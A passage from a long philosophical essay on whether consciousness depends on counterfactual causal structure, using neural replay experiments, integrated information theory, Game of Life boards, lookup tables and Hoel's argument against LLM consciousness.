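The paper also discusses which steps various theories of consciousness would reject. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field can reject the third step, since cutting up the brain changes the field. Integrated information theory rejects the first step. According to the paper, nothing in several other theories rules out a scattered mind. One of these is global workspace theory, under which a person is conscious of information when her brain broadcasts it widely to other processes.

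SelfAwarePatterns' *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?* (2022), a blog post about the preprint, denies that the thought experiment challenges the major theories. This seems fair, at least for global workspace theory. Broadcasting means that one part of the brain sends something to other parts that use it. Under the clamp, every part follows its own recording, so the activity looks like broadcasting, but no part uses anything sent by another. Gidon and colleagues would ask whether the theory always included this condition or adds it only to avoid scattered minds.

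They also argue for the replay by comparing the brain to other organs. If we replayed a heartbeat into the cells of a heart, the heart would pump blood, even though its cells no longer affected one another. A stomach replayed in the same way would digest food, so they ask why the brain should be an exception. The comparison works only if experience is like pumping, which is an effect on something else. If experience is more like multiplying, how the parts produce the result also matters, and a replay would not be enough.

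Whether replay preserves experience also has practical consequences. If it does, an experiment that replays an animal's agony hurts the animal. If it does not, the animal feels no more than it would under deep anaesthesia, and a visual implant for the blind could reach a point where stimulating more neurons makes the patient see less.

### A clamp with nothing to do

In the 2022 experiment, the neurons no longer affect one another, so it is ordinary playback. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) look for a replay that removes only the counterfactual dependence. They simulate a visual system with two input nodes and five cortical neurons, called *a* to *e*. Each cortical neuron receives signals from the three before it in a ring. A green light turns on both input nodes, which make *a* and *b* fire, and *a* and *b* together set off the rest. Red light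 makes only *b* fire and blue only *a*, and one firing neuron is not enough to set off the others. All five therefore fire only when the light is green.

The simulation records the voltage of every cortical neuron during the green light and then replays the recording in one of two ways. A feedforward replay overwrites the neurons' activity regardless of what they are doing. A feedback replay works like a laboratory voltage clamp and injects current only where a neuron departs from the recording.

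The researchers tried the feedback replay with different lights. In darkness, the clamp injected the same current that the input nodes would have supplied. With a red light, *b* already had its input, so the clamp supplied only the current that *a* was missing. All five neurons fired as if the light were green. With a green light, the neurons followed the recording unaided, so the clamp injected no current.

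The paper calls this last case "Nothing type II", to distinguish it from "Nothing type I", in which the amplifier is switched off. In both cases the neurons fire at the same times and cause one another to fire. But with the amplifier on, they would have fired the same way whatever the colour of the light. If a visual experience requires a computation that distinguishes green from other colours, switching on the amplifier must change or end the experience without doing anything to the neurons. The paper therefore calls the feedback replay a "counterfactual eraser".

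We can build the same device for the coffee board. Each light gets a corrector that compares it with the recorded frame and, if they differ, resets it before its neighbours respond. On an undisturbed morning the correctors never act, and the rule produces every frame. If someone deletes the end of a blinker or adds a cell above its centre, a corrector undoes the change and the upright blinker still appears. Every cell acts on its neighbours at every step, yet changing a cell would not affect them. This reverses the arrangement in Olympia, where a recording runs while a computer stands by.

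The corrector is a better test than Muhlestein's projector because it doesn't give any signal a second cause. The neighbours' lamps are the only source of light, so nobody can object that the recording supplies some of it.

### What the simulation adds

The simulation defines the set-up precisely and shows that the feedback replay needs to supply only the missing input. That input can fall to zero while the replay still controls what would happen under a different light. Much of this follows from how a voltage clamp works, but readers can run the published code to see that no hidden disturbance is needed.

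The five-neuron simulation can't provide evidence about experience, and the argument doesn't require the simulated neurons to see green. Gidon and colleagues use the network as a placeholder and invite readers to substitute whatever computation they think matters. The conclusion that the replay changes consciousness comes from the computational hypothesis, not from any measurement.

The simulated clamp injects no current, but it isn't doing strictly "nothing", because the computer still has to work out at every step that the current is zero. A real amplifier would also be measuring the neurons all the time. A real brain is noisy too, so it would never match an earlier recording exactly. The paper accepts this and says the clamp would cancel the new noise and put back the old. But then the clamp would be injecting current, and the special case would no longer be exact.

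The paper compares its device with one from a 1969 thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt, in which a man named Jones has decided to do something wrong. A device in his brain, which he doesn't know about, would make him do it if he changed his mind, but he doesn't, and the device stays inactive. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible although he couldn't have done otherwise. If we replace the device with a counterfactual eraser, a computational functionalist may have to say that Jones acted voluntarily with diminished experience or none. The comparison helps anyone who thinks that experience, like Jones's responsibility, depends on what actually causes what.

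### Replies to the replay argument

Campero and colleagues, including Aru, list the counterfactual problem among objections to computational functionalism that don't directly rule out consciousness in digital systems. The 2025 paper goes further, saying that the danger lies in attributing consciousness to machines that lack it. The replay argument gives little support for this by itself because, as the paper says, clamping living neurons would erase their counterfactuals too.

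The paper suggests that experience may depend instead on "natural" counterfactuals, such as how brain tissue would respond to a change in temperature or acidity, and that nobody can erase these without altering the brain. It's not clear that this helps, because a more elaborate clamp could be set to cancel the effects of temperature changes too, and it would also do nothing if the temperature stayed the same.

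Functionalists can accept the result and deny that it is a paradox. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* requires an implementation to hold across all the inputs and disturbances for which the computation is defined, and it compares systems by how their internal parts would respond to interference. By this standard, the clamped network has a different organisation, since forcing *a* to stay silent would no longer affect its neighbours. Anyone who adopts this standard has to accept that an amplifier can end an experience just by being ready to act, the consequence Maudlin found incredible.

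The same paper also requires the organisation to belong to the system itself, which suggests another reply. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped the box. Similarly, the neurons may keep all their dispositions while the clamp is set to mask them. If the computation depends on those dispositions and on the working connections between the neurons, the clamp doesn't change it, and the participant still sees green. This fits Klein's dispositional account of implementation and gives the result most people would expect when the clamp does nothing.

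Gidon and colleagues argue that the clamp has become part of the machine, because with the clamp on, a different light could no longer lead the network into different states. But the foam also changes what would happen if the box fell, and nobody counts it as part of the glass. This reply would be weaker if the correctors were inside the cells from the start, because it would then be hard to say which dispositions were the cells' own.

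## Physical causal structure and substitution by tables (2014 onward)

According to integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi founded, an experience consists of the ways in which a system's physical parts can affect one another, regardless of which computation they perform. Once someone switches on correctors that watch every cell, changing one cell no longer changes its neighbours. IIT therefore implies that the correctors change the experience or end it, even if they never act.

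### Cutting the board

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from experience and find five properties that every conceivable experience has. An experience exists for whoever has it, and it is specific, unified, definite and structured. For example, someone facing a white wall sees its left and right halves in one experience (unified), and her view has a border that leaves out whatever is behind her head (definite).

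They then turn each property into a requirement on physical units. The units must be able to affect one another, and must do so as a single whole. To test for this, they consider the ways of cutting a set of units into parts by replacing the signals from one part to another with random ones. φ (phi) measures how much less the present state determines about the previous and next states after the least damaging cut. If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero and the set isn't a whole. According to IIT, among overlapping sets, only the one with the highest φ, called a complex, is conscious. Its experience is identical to the full structure of causes and effects among its units in their present state.

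A cut can block signals in one direction and leave the return path open. In a feed-forward system, later units send nothing back to earlier ones, so cutting the return path changes nothing and the system's φ is zero. Tononi and Koch (2015) therefore deny that feed-forward networks have experience, however complicated they are.

Albantakis and Tononi (2015) apply these methods to systems of simple elements with local update rules, and we can do the same for the blinker. Suppose the blinker is flat, and each of the 25 cells has its own circuit, with wires to its eight neighbours, and counts as one unit. If we cut the outgoing signals of the top-left corner cell, its neighbours receive a random signal from it instead. The cell diagonally inward from the corner is dead and already has two live neighbours, so it comes to life whenever the random signal is "on". The intact board will certainly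 show the upright blinker next, but the cut board shows it only half the time. Every other one-way cut also makes the upright blinker less than certain, so the board as a whole has φ above zero.

Under IIT, a board of linked cells could therefore have some experience, but not necessarily of coffee, because the experience would depend on the causal structure of the cells rather than of the brain they simulate. That structure needn't resemble the woman's, since each cell has eight neighbours while a neuron can have thousands of connections. A group of cells can count as one unit if the group is itself irreducible, so there is a small chance that a coarser description would look more like a brain. But IIT doesn't support the thought experiment's assumption that she smells the coffee whenever the rule drives the lights.

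### Silent cells and disabled cells

The corner cell is dead in both of the blinker's frames. It still contributes to φ, because its neighbour would respond if the corner cell came on. The same is true of all 22 dead cells around the flat blinker. If the engineer disables the corner cell so that it can never come on, the blinker blinks as before. But the cell can no longer affect anything, so it is no longer part of the complex and the experience changes.

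Maudlin found a consequence like this incredible, but supporters of IIT reject his principle that experience supervenes on physical activity. They can add that their view doesn't make the present depend on events that never happen, because a cell has the power to affect its neighbour now, whether or not it uses that power. This reasonably answers the charge that the view is mysterious, but makes it no easier to believe that disabling a silent cell would change how coffee smells.

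### Dark boards

In 2014 Scott Aaronson objected that IIT assigns large amounts of consciousness to simple grids of identical units. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he remarks that a line of such units isn't conscious even by IIT's standards, but that arranging them in a two-dimensional grid is enough for IIT to count them as conscious. This is roughly because cutting one link divides a line of any length in two, while cutting a grid down the middle breaks a link in every row.

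Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious and, by Aaronson's count, gave four arguments for believing IIT anyway. Aaronson admired his consistency, but compared him to someone who learns that their theory implies the Moon is made of peanut butter and cheerfully agrees. Tononi's position is less arbitrary than this comparison suggests, because IIT also includes an explanation of why space feels extended. A supporter can therefore suppose that an idle grid experiences something like bare space.

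An empty Life board isn't an example of Aaronson's grid, although it looks like an ideal one. Suppose we cut the outgoing signals of any one cell. Each neighbour then receives one random signal and seven "off" signals. A birth needs three live neighbours, so every cell is still certain to stay dead. The cut makes no difference, so φ is zero. The same is true of any smaller group of cells, at least if each cell counts as one unit and each step as one update. On a large board, a complex can include only cells within two steps of a live one, so the complex around a glider would have to travel across the board with it.

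The result depends on Life's rule. If the engineer rewires the board so that a cell comes on whenever an odd number of its neighbours are live, an empty board still stays empty for ever. But a single random signal can now switch on any neighbour that receives it, so every cut matters and φ is above zero. IIT therefore implies that, of two permanently dark boards of the same size, one has an experience and the other does not. Aaronson's objection still applies, because this difference does not depend on what either board does.

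### Simulating four gates

Most machines that have run Life keep the board in memory and update it with a processor, rather than being built as grids of linked cells. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) apply IIT to a machine of this type. They simulate PQRS, a system of four logic gates, on a basic stored-program computer. The computer does everything the four gates do.

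A revised version of *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022), an essay on free will, summarises the results. The four gates form one complex, with φ above zero and many causes and effects among its parts. The 117-gate computer as a whole has a φ of zero. Some of its parts, such as the memory registers and the clock, have a φ above zero on their own, but the structures they form are trivial and would be the same whichever system the computer was simulating.

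This last finding matters most for the coffee board. It implies that if an ordinary processor runs the board, the machine experiences next to nothing, and changing the woman's coffee to tea or her pleasure to agony makes no difference to what it experiences. Brent Meeker had defended lookup by pointing out that even in an ordinary run, the processor switches each cell, not the neighbouring cells. On IIT, this means the ordinary run was never conscious in the relevant way.

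Findlay and colleagues derive their result from IIT without measuring anything, so someone who doubts IIT can take the result as a reason to doubt it more. *Consciousness* (2014) defends the same conclusion by comparing it to a computer simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the machine. That comparison assumes that experience is like gravity and unlike multiplication, so it won't persuade a functionalist. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* makes the fairer demand that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious should identify the structure it lacks. Findlay and colleagues do identify one, so a functionalist has to argue that consciousness doesn't require it.

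### The table and the recording

IIT readily implies that the recorded lights have no experience as a group during playback. They receive their states from storage and send nothing back, so cutting their outgoing signals would make no difference. The clock that advances the frames may be a tiny complex, as it is in Findlay's computer.

The verdict on a whole-board table depends on how somebody builds it. If the table is in the memory of an ordinary computer, the result for the 117 gates presumably carries over. For the small board, though, the engineer could in principle give each of the 33,554,432 entries its own wire, which comes on when the lights match that entry and then sets the next lights. A single lookup is feed-forward, because the address goes in and the entry comes out. But the new lights form the next address, so signals on the board travel in a loop, and part of this machine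 might have a φ above zero. Its structure would still be very different from the linked board's, because each light would reach 33,554,432 wires instead of eight neighbours.

Earlier tests of the whole-board table checked how the lights respond to changes, and the table matched the rule. IIT also takes account of everything between the lights, so under IIT, matching responses at one level can't guarantee the same experience. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that two systems can even share all their whole-system state transitions and differ in their cause-effect structures. Campero and colleagues give an example with three systems of three binary units. Each system steps through the same cycle of eight states when its input is on, waits when the input is off, and signals at the same point in the cycle. The units are connected differently in each system,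 so the systems use different bit patterns for the eight states and have different cause-effect structures, which IIT identifies with experience.

IIT does not favour living tissue. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were close enough to a brain's, while an ordinary computer would break up into many unimportant parts whatever software it ran. Schwitzgebel classes IIT as potentially more liberal about machine consciousness than rival theories, because it implies that engineers could easily design systems with as much consciousness as they liked. So someone who accepts IIT can agree that the material is irrelevant, but must reject the idea that a program brings the same experience on any hardware that can run it.

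*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) disputes this verdict on simulated brains. The difficulty appears if the engineer disconnects the linked cells one at a time and hands their work to a shared processor. Each cell still responds to its neighbours as the rule requires, and the woman on the board goes on talking about her coffee. If the linked board did experience something, IIT implies that it loses that experience along the way, although nothing said on the board can reveal the loss.

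### Unfolding the board

The claim about silent cells suggests an experiment. Researchers would find neurons that are inactive while a person looks at a blank wall, then use a drug to keep them inactive. IIT predicts that her experience will change, and a theory based only on activity predicts that it won't. But if the neurons would have stayed silent anyway, and the drug does nothing else, every other neuron fires as before. She therefore says the same words with or without the drug, so her report can't favour either theory.

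In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a similar problem in general form, called the unfolding argument. They directed it at theories that tie consciousness to a system's causal structure, especially IIT. The argument relies on the fact that a feed-forward network can reproduce the input-output behavior of a recurrent network (a neural network with feedback) to any desired accuracy.

The engineer unfolds a board that updates six times by replacing it with a stack of seven boards. Each cell above the bottom board has a circuit that applies Life's rule to the cell directly below it and that cell's eight neighbours, and signals only travel upwards. The stack gives the right sequence for any starting pattern. If he sets the bottom board to a horizontal blinker, the boards above show it vertical, then horizontal, and so on. If he removes the right-hand end of the bottom blinker, every higher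 board is empty.

Nothing in the stack affects anything below it, so its φ is zero, and under IIT it is no more conscious than playback. But it has all the counterfactual dependence that playback lacks. Someone might think that a recording loses the smell of coffee because its states don't depend on one another. She may agree with a supporter of IIT about the recording, but her reason doesn't apply to the unfolded board, and the IIT supporter's does.

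*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) gives a small electronic example. It describes two circuits that operate a tollbooth, each with three bits of memory. Their internal states correspond one to one, and they behave identically. One circuit has feedback among its bits and a φ above zero, and the other has none and a φ of zero. (The verdict treats each memory element as a single unit. A flip-flop, the element that stores a bit, uses feedback among its own gates, so a finer analysis would find small loops in both circuits.)

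Scientists usually learn about a person's experience from what she says or does. If a recurrent system and its unfolded version always produce the same reports and behavior, this evidence can't show that only one of them is conscious. Doerig and colleagues conclude that a causal-structure theory is false if we trust the unfolded version's reports and untestable if we don't.

### Whose reports count?

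Supporters of IIT reply that consciousness depends on what a system is, not on what it does. They start from their own experience and test the theory on human beings, the clearest cases of consciousness. If the theory succeeds there, they extend it to systems whose reports they have no independent reason to trust. On this view, an unfolded network that outputs "I see red" is no more a counterexample to IIT than a recording of a person saying the same words.

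The reply is right that whether a report counts as evidence depends on its source. When the woman on a playback board praises her coffee, hardly anyone thinks this settles whether she smells it. But limiting the tests to humans doesn't remove the difficulty entirely, because the experiment with silent neurons is done on a human. IIT predicts a change in the subject's experience that leaves all the subject's reports the same. A supporter has to believe this prediction because of other predictions that can be tested. This is ordinary in science, but only if those other predictions are well confirmed, which is a lot to ask at present. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, says he knows of no theory of consciousness that experiments have ruled out, and he counts a large head-to-head trial of IIT and its main rival among the failed attempts.

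The problem affects functionalism as well as IIT. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* describes an earlier version of its theory, on which two states are the same if they lead to the same outputs for every possible series of future inputs. This makes a lookup table, an unfolded network and a recurrent network equivalent whenever their outward behaviour agrees. Oddly, it also makes all states of the coffee board the same, with or without a woman on it, because the board has no inputs or outputs. The current version adds a condition about how each of the system's internal mechanisms responds to interference with the others. This distinguishes a board with a woman on it from an empty one, but it also distinguishes systems that behave alike, as IIT does.

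### Hoel's two horns

Erik Hoel argues that nearly every theory faces this choice. In earlier work with Johannes Kleiner, he distinguished a theory's prediction, which is based on how a system works, from an experimenter's inference, which is based on the system's reports and behaviour. A test compares the two. If replacing the system with another that has the same inputs and outputs changes the prediction but not the inference, Hoel counts the theory as false. If the prediction can't change unless the behaviour does, the two can never disagree, and he calls the theory trivial.

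Hoel extends this to functionalism by replacing programs instead of hardware. Every computable function has a shortest program that computes it. If a theory's prediction about consciousness differs between that program and some longer one, the prediction changes while behaviour stays the same. If the prediction is the same for every program that computes the function, it depends only on the function, and therefore only on behaviour.

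He then applies the argument to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. A model that no longer learns gives a fixed range of responses to each text, so a very wide network with a single layer between input and output can approximate it. A lookup table can in turn reproduce the network. Hoel thinks a theory could assess the table only by its inputs and outputs, so only a trivial theory could call it conscious. If a theory relies on a property that distinguishes the model from the network or the table, that property disappears somewhere along this chain while the behaviour stays the same, so the theory fails by mismatch. Hoel concludes that LLMs aren't conscious.

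In his newsletter post *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, Hoel says that readers need to accept only that a scientific theory of consciousness should be falsifiable and non-trivial. The proof also assumes that trivial theories are false, as Hoel acknowledges in the paper, and that some non-trivial, testable theory is available. Without these assumptions, he has shown at most that no testable theory could imply that an LLM is conscious.

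Hoel also uses the table in two ways that are in tension. He counts a theory as false if it calls the model conscious and the table unconscious, which requires the table's fluent replies to be evidence that the table is conscious. But he has already classed the table as a system that no acceptable theory could call conscious. If we know that, its replies aren't evidence of consciousness, and the theory has made no mistake about it. Hoel could answer that the model's replies then aren't evidence either, and he does say that anyone who dismisses such behaviour has no particular reason to think an LLM is conscious. That seems fair, but lacking a reason to think an LLM is conscious doesn't disprove that it is.

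The table in Hoel's proof is close to Block's conversation machine. Hoel describes it as static, with no memory and no flow of information between parts. A whole-board table includes the lights, which carry information from each step to the next, so his argument doesn't apply to it even if he is right about his own table.

### A table of 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes

*Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, a June 2026 blog post by julianrdcosta, argues that the table can't exist. He agrees that size makes no difference for the times table. A 100-cell memory and a small multiplying circuit both fit in a calculator, and nobody could tell them apart by their answers. But he thinks size does matter for a language model. His example is Pythia 12B, a fairly small model that takes up about 40 gigabytes and reads up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a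 vocabulary of 50,688. He calculates that a table of its outputs for every possible input would need 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes.

The figure is right if each entry stores eight bytes for each possible next token. There are about 4.4 × 10⁹⁶³⁵ inputs of full length, and shorter inputs add almost nothing to the total. Storing only the most likely next token, in two bytes, would make the table about 200,000 times smaller, but it would still need about 10⁹⁶³⁶ bytes.

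julianrdcosta argues that an inference has to be empirical, so Hoel needs a table that someone can run and observe. Since there can't be one, there is nothing to compare with the model. He adds that if we do meet a machine that converses like an LLM, we can be sure that it has some non-trivial internal structure, because a bare table wouldn't fit in the galaxy.

This is a good argument, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the title. It shows that any device of realistic size that behaves like the model must store the answers in a compressed form and work them out when asked, so it isn't really a lookup table. This doesn't settle whether the device is conscious. The post gives no argument that non-trivial structure is enough for consciousness, and a multiplying circuit has some of that structure too.

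A reply under the post, evidently from Hoel, says that the paper never required anyone to build the substitutes. He argues that if we could describe a machine that would refute general relativity, we wouldn't defend the theory by saying the machine was too big. He adds that the table is only the last in a chain of substitutes, and that the one-layer network or the shortest program would work just as well.

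He is right about the first point. We defined the table by its outputs, so we would learn nothing by running it. The one-layer network is less help than he suggests, because the version that matches the table directly needs a separate unit for every possible input and is also impossible to build. A narrower network may exist, but how narrow depends on the model.

The objection is a bigger problem for Hoel's explanation of why his argument applies more strongly to LLMs than to people. His first reason is that known methods make the model's substitutes "literally constructible", while a human's may be ill-defined. For any model of interest, though, the table can be specified but not built. Aaronson's table for a person's side of a bounded conversation is also finite. People therefore have such a table too, at least for conversation, unless size matters, in which case the LLM doesn't have one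 either. Hoel can still say that a human's full range of behaviour is harder to specify than a model's, but the contrast now has to rest mostly on his other reason, learning.

### A woman who learns

Hoel thinks that a theory could avoid the dilemma by basing consciousness on continual learning. He calls a system static if the same input always produces the same output, leaving aside randomness and changes that the inputs didn't cause. A lookup table is static, and he thinks a deployed LLM is too, because it rereads the whole conversation before each reply and the same text would give the same probabilities at any time. A static table can't replace a person who learns from each exchange unless its input includes her entire history, which Hoel says changes the function it computes.

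We can try this on the coffee board by letting someone type questions at one edge, which the pattern on the board carries to the woman. If he asks the same question twice, her second answer may be different, because she remembers the first. Life's rule hasn't changed; her memory is in the lights. With a whole-board table that covers the typed input, the entries don't change either, her memory is still in the lights, and she gives the same two answers as under Life's rule.

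So if the lights are part of the system, she learns under both the rule and the table. If they are only external memory for the table, they are also external to the circuits that count neighbours, and she learns under neither. Hoel's criterion therefore can't distinguish these two boards, but it does exclude the recording, in which her next remark appears on schedule regardless of what anyone types.

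Hoel also mentions a stricter possibility, that the learning behind consciousness might leave no memory that anything could read or write separately. Brains may learn this way, but a Life board can't, because its circuits work by reading some lights and setting others. Under this condition, the woman would have no experience even while the rule drives every cell.

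## Actual causes and cells that stay dead (2019 onward)

According to integrated information theory, disabling a cell that was never going to come on changes the experience. Someone who finds this hard to believe might count only the causes at work during a run. Michael St Jules tried out such a view on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the discussion soon turned to the Game of Life.

### Neurons that never fire

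St Jules (2022), in *Consciousness, counterfactual robustness and absurdity*, considers a neuron that stays silent during a stretch of brain activity. If it had disappeared beforehand, the other neurons would have fired just as they did, and the person would have said the same things. But if experience requires counterfactual dependence (he calls it robustness), losing the neuron could change or end her experience, because the neuron would have made a difference if events had gone differently. He compares this to "spooky action from alternate histories". He asks the reader to imagine being tortured while the idle neurons vanish. The victim would go on screaming and begging, and it is hard to believe that she would have stopped feeling anything.

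Derek Shiller replied in the comments that not firing is something a neuron can do, just as firing is. St Jules agreed that an idle neuron makes a physical difference by being there, but pointed out that it had no influence on the rest of the brain at the time, so empty space could have taken its place. Shiller then imagined a brain whose neurons appear just in time to act on the next ones and then vanish. St Jules thought he would still be conscious with such a brain, as long as the signals still got through.

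Giving up counterfactual robustness also creates a problem, because if only the pattern of actual events matters, the same pattern might occur in unexpected places. St Jules estimates that a human brain produces at most 10¹⁴ firings per second, while a litre of water contains at least 10²⁵ atoms, all exerting forces on one another. He worries that some of the interactions in an ordinary wall might match those in the brain of someone in agony. He concludes that every theory of consciousness has absurd consequences, whether or not it requires robustness. Still, he leans towards identifying each experience with the particular physical events that make it up.

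The problem of the wall may be less serious than St Jules feared. When he tried to match neurons with particles, he noticed that a neuron fires because of the signals it receives, whereas the force a particle exerts on the next one isn't caused by the force another particle exerted on it. To be conscious, a wall would therefore need long chains of events that each respond to the one before, and he suspected that this might make conscious walls incredibly unlikely.

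He tentatively proposed counting only active signals. A neuron contributes if it has just received a signal, has just fired, and has sent a signal that removing the neuron would have prevented. The only alternative to consider is one in which the neuron is gone. He wasn't sure how well this would carry over to Life.

### Silence on the blinker board

Another commenter, ML, had brought up the Game of Life. Machines built in Life often represent a bit by the presence or absence of a glider. ML argued that if a missing glider can make a difference, dead cells must be able to have effects, which suggests that every cell affects its neighbours, even when it is dead. But then we could draw causal arrows almost anywhere on a completely dead board, and ML didn't think that could be right either. St Jules answered that counting the effects of dead cells on other dead cells seems to bring robustness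 back. On his proposal, dead cells send no signals, so there is no consciousness on a dead board.

The blinker at first seems to support him. Its flat and upright forms share the centre cell, so only five of the board's 25 cells are ever live. The other 20 never send a signal, so the engineer can switch them off, making them stay dark whatever happens, and the blinker blinks as before.

The births are harder to explain. When the blinker is flat, the cell just above the centre comes to life because exactly three of its neighbours are live. Its other five neighbours are dead, and all five are among the 20 cells that the engineer can switch off. The birth depends on these five as much as on the three live ones, because if any one of the five had been live, the cell would have had four live neighbours and stayed dead.

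Deaths don't fit the proposal. The left end of the flat blinker dies because it has only one live neighbour, the centre. The signal from the centre doesn't kill it, since it would also have died with no live neighbours. To survive, it needed a second signal, which any of its seven dead neighbours could have supplied by being live. Two cells die this way at every step of the blinker. St Jules's test misses the role of the dead neighbours because it compares each cell only with a case in which that cell is missing, and a missing cell sends no signal, just like a dead one.

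Which cells are silent also depends on the hardware. Suppose the engineer rebuilds the board so that dead cells are lit and live cells are dark, and adjusts the circuits to match. The board goes through the same generations under the same rule, but now 22 of the 25 lights are sending signals at any moment, and all 25 send signals when the board is empty. If experience depends on active signals, this change of encoding could affect it, which is a difficulty for anyone who accepts substrate independence.

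The distinction is less arbitrary for neurons, because firing and resting are very different physical processes. But a neuron may fire only because another neuron that would have inhibited it stayed silent.

### What counts as an actual cause

Actual causation concerns whether one particular event caused another, such as whether one man's smoking caused his cancer, rather than general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". The simplest criterion is the but-for test that lawyers use, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first.

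The but-for test fails when there is a backup cause. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so by this test her throw wasn't a cause.

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, handle such cases by describing a situation as a set of variables and equations for how each depends on the others. Roughly, one event is an actual cause of another if both happened, the second would not have happened without the first when we hold certain other variables fixed, and the cause includes nothing superfluous. The main difficulty is deciding what we may hold fixed. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes that we hold variables fixed only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and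 remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact, so her throw was a cause.

For the birth above the centre of the blinker, all eight neighbours pass the but-for test without any such device, since turning off a live one leaves two live neighbours and turning on a dead one makes four. Halpern proves that anything that passes this test is a cause under his definition and both earlier versions. The five dead neighbours are therefore causes of the birth in the same sense as the three live ones.

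Under Halpern's definition, some idle machinery makes no causal difference. ML imagined someone who predicts a person's every action, hides cameras around her, and sets a bomb to go off if she does anything else. She can no longer respond to different circumstances as she used to, though nobody has touched her. If we hold fixed that the bomb doesn't explode, her thoughts still cause her actions in the usual way. Similarly, lights still cause one another's states when correctors would reset any light that departed from a recording but never have to act. Maudlin's idle copies of Klara also make no difference, and the water levels still have no effect on Olympia's arm.

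On a board with a whole-board table, we need 52 of the table's 33,554,432 entries to find which single cells pass the but-for test. These are the entries for the flat and upright blinkers and for every board that differs from one of them in a single cell. The machine reads only two of these entries during the run, so the definition greatly reduces the number of unused possibilities but doesn't eliminate them all.

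Instructions that never come into play still matter, because the actual causes of a birth can depend on them. The altered rule gives the same blinker but kills a live cell with three live neighbours. Under that rule, the cell above the centre comes to life partly because it was dead, whereas under the ordinary rule its own state makes no difference.

Causes also depend on which variables we include in the model. Halpern and Pearl describe a doctor who forgets to treat a patient, which is a cause of the patient still being sick the next day. If 99 other doctors at the hospital could have treated him, their omissions are causes too, but only if the model has variables for them. Halpern and Pearl consider this an advantage, because people can argue about which model is better. That works well in a court, but whether somebody smells coffee can't depend on which cells we choose to include in a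 model.

### Averaging over every possible input

In *What Caused What?* (2019), Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues consider more possibilities than Halpern does. Their definition uses principles from integrated information theory. For the state of a single cell, it amounts to finding the smallest set of earlier states that most raises the probability of that state, averaged over everything the remaining cells could have been doing. In the 2017 preprint of the same title, they justify this by arguing that a mechanism is fully described only by how it responds to every possible input, so the analysis needs to include inputs that may never occur.

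In one of their examples, a unit comes on if at least three of its four inputs are on. When exactly three are on, those three are the cause, and the input that is off is not part of it. This fits St Jules's intuition about idle neurons. Another unit comes on only if exactly one of its three inputs is on. When it does, the cause includes the two inputs that are off, because "a dot is only a dot if the other inputs are '0'".

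Births in Life are like the second example. The cell above the centre is certain to be live only when the states of all eight neighbours are fixed, so the actual cause of its birth is the three live neighbours and the five dead ones together. Of the 512 possible patterns of a cell and its neighbours, 140 lead to a live cell, so the strength of this cause is log₂(512/140), or about 1.87 bits.

If the engineer switches off the 20 cells that are never live, we can treat their dead state as a fixed background condition, as Albantakis and colleagues do with a voter who always votes no. The actual cause of the birth then shrinks from all eight neighbours to the three live ones, even though the run and everything the working cells do stay the same.

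These definitions also confirm ML's suspicion about dead boards. By Halpern's definition, any three of the nine cells in a dead neighbourhood jointly cause the middle one to stay dead, because it would be live at the next step if those three had been live. Every cell on a dead board therefore has 84 such causes. By the measure that Albantakis and colleagues use, staying dead has a weaker cause than the birth, but its strength is still about 0.46 bits.

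ML wondered whether information might help, since it is trivial to prove that a dead board stays dead, while the only way to predict a complicated board may be to run it. This distinguishes a dead board from a busy one, but not a computed run from a recording, because the frames of a complicated run are equally hard to predict whether the rule or the recording produces them.

The definitions also give different results when two causes are each sufficient, as with the lamp and the film on Muhlestein's projected board. Halpern and Pearl count each as a cause, Halpern counts only the two together as a cause, and Albantakis and colleagues leave it undetermined which of the two is the cause.

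### Three requirements

Someone who says that a recording has the wrong causal structure could mean any of three things.

- **Full response:** the system would produce the correct next state from every possible board.
- **Dependence in the run:** each state depends on the states that immediately led to it, if we hold fixed whatever else actually happened.
- **Active signal:** one part brings about a change in another by sending it something, such as light or a nerve impulse.

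| Board | Full response | Dependence in the run | Active signal between cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | yes | yes | for births and survival, but not deaths |
| Neighbourhood table | yes | yes | same as the rule |
| Whole-board table | yes | yes | same as the rule, by way of the machine that reads the lights |
| Playback | no | no | none |
| Rule, with the 20 never-live cells switched off | no | yes, among the other five cells | same as the rule |

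All three requirements exclude playback. The recording sends a signal to the lights, but no light sends a signal that affects another light. If we allow signals to pass through a central machine, as we must for an ordinary computer too, none of the requirements distinguishes either complete table from the rule.

They disagree about the board with 20 cells switched off. If someone adds a live cell above the centre of the flat blinker, the next board should have seven live cells, but this one has only five because two of the cells that should come on are switched off. This difference never appears if the blinker is left undisturbed. Only 16 of the original 200 connections between cells still join two cells that can change.

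On a board big enough for a mind, many cells would presumably stay dead all morning. If experience requires the full response, switching these cells off ends the experience of smelling coffee, even though every other cell behaves as it would have anyway. This is as hard to accept as the claim that a tortured person would stop feeling pain if her idle neurons vanished. Requiring an active signal avoids that result, but it leaves cell deaths unexplained and makes the experience depend on whether the engineer represents a dead cell by darkness or by light.

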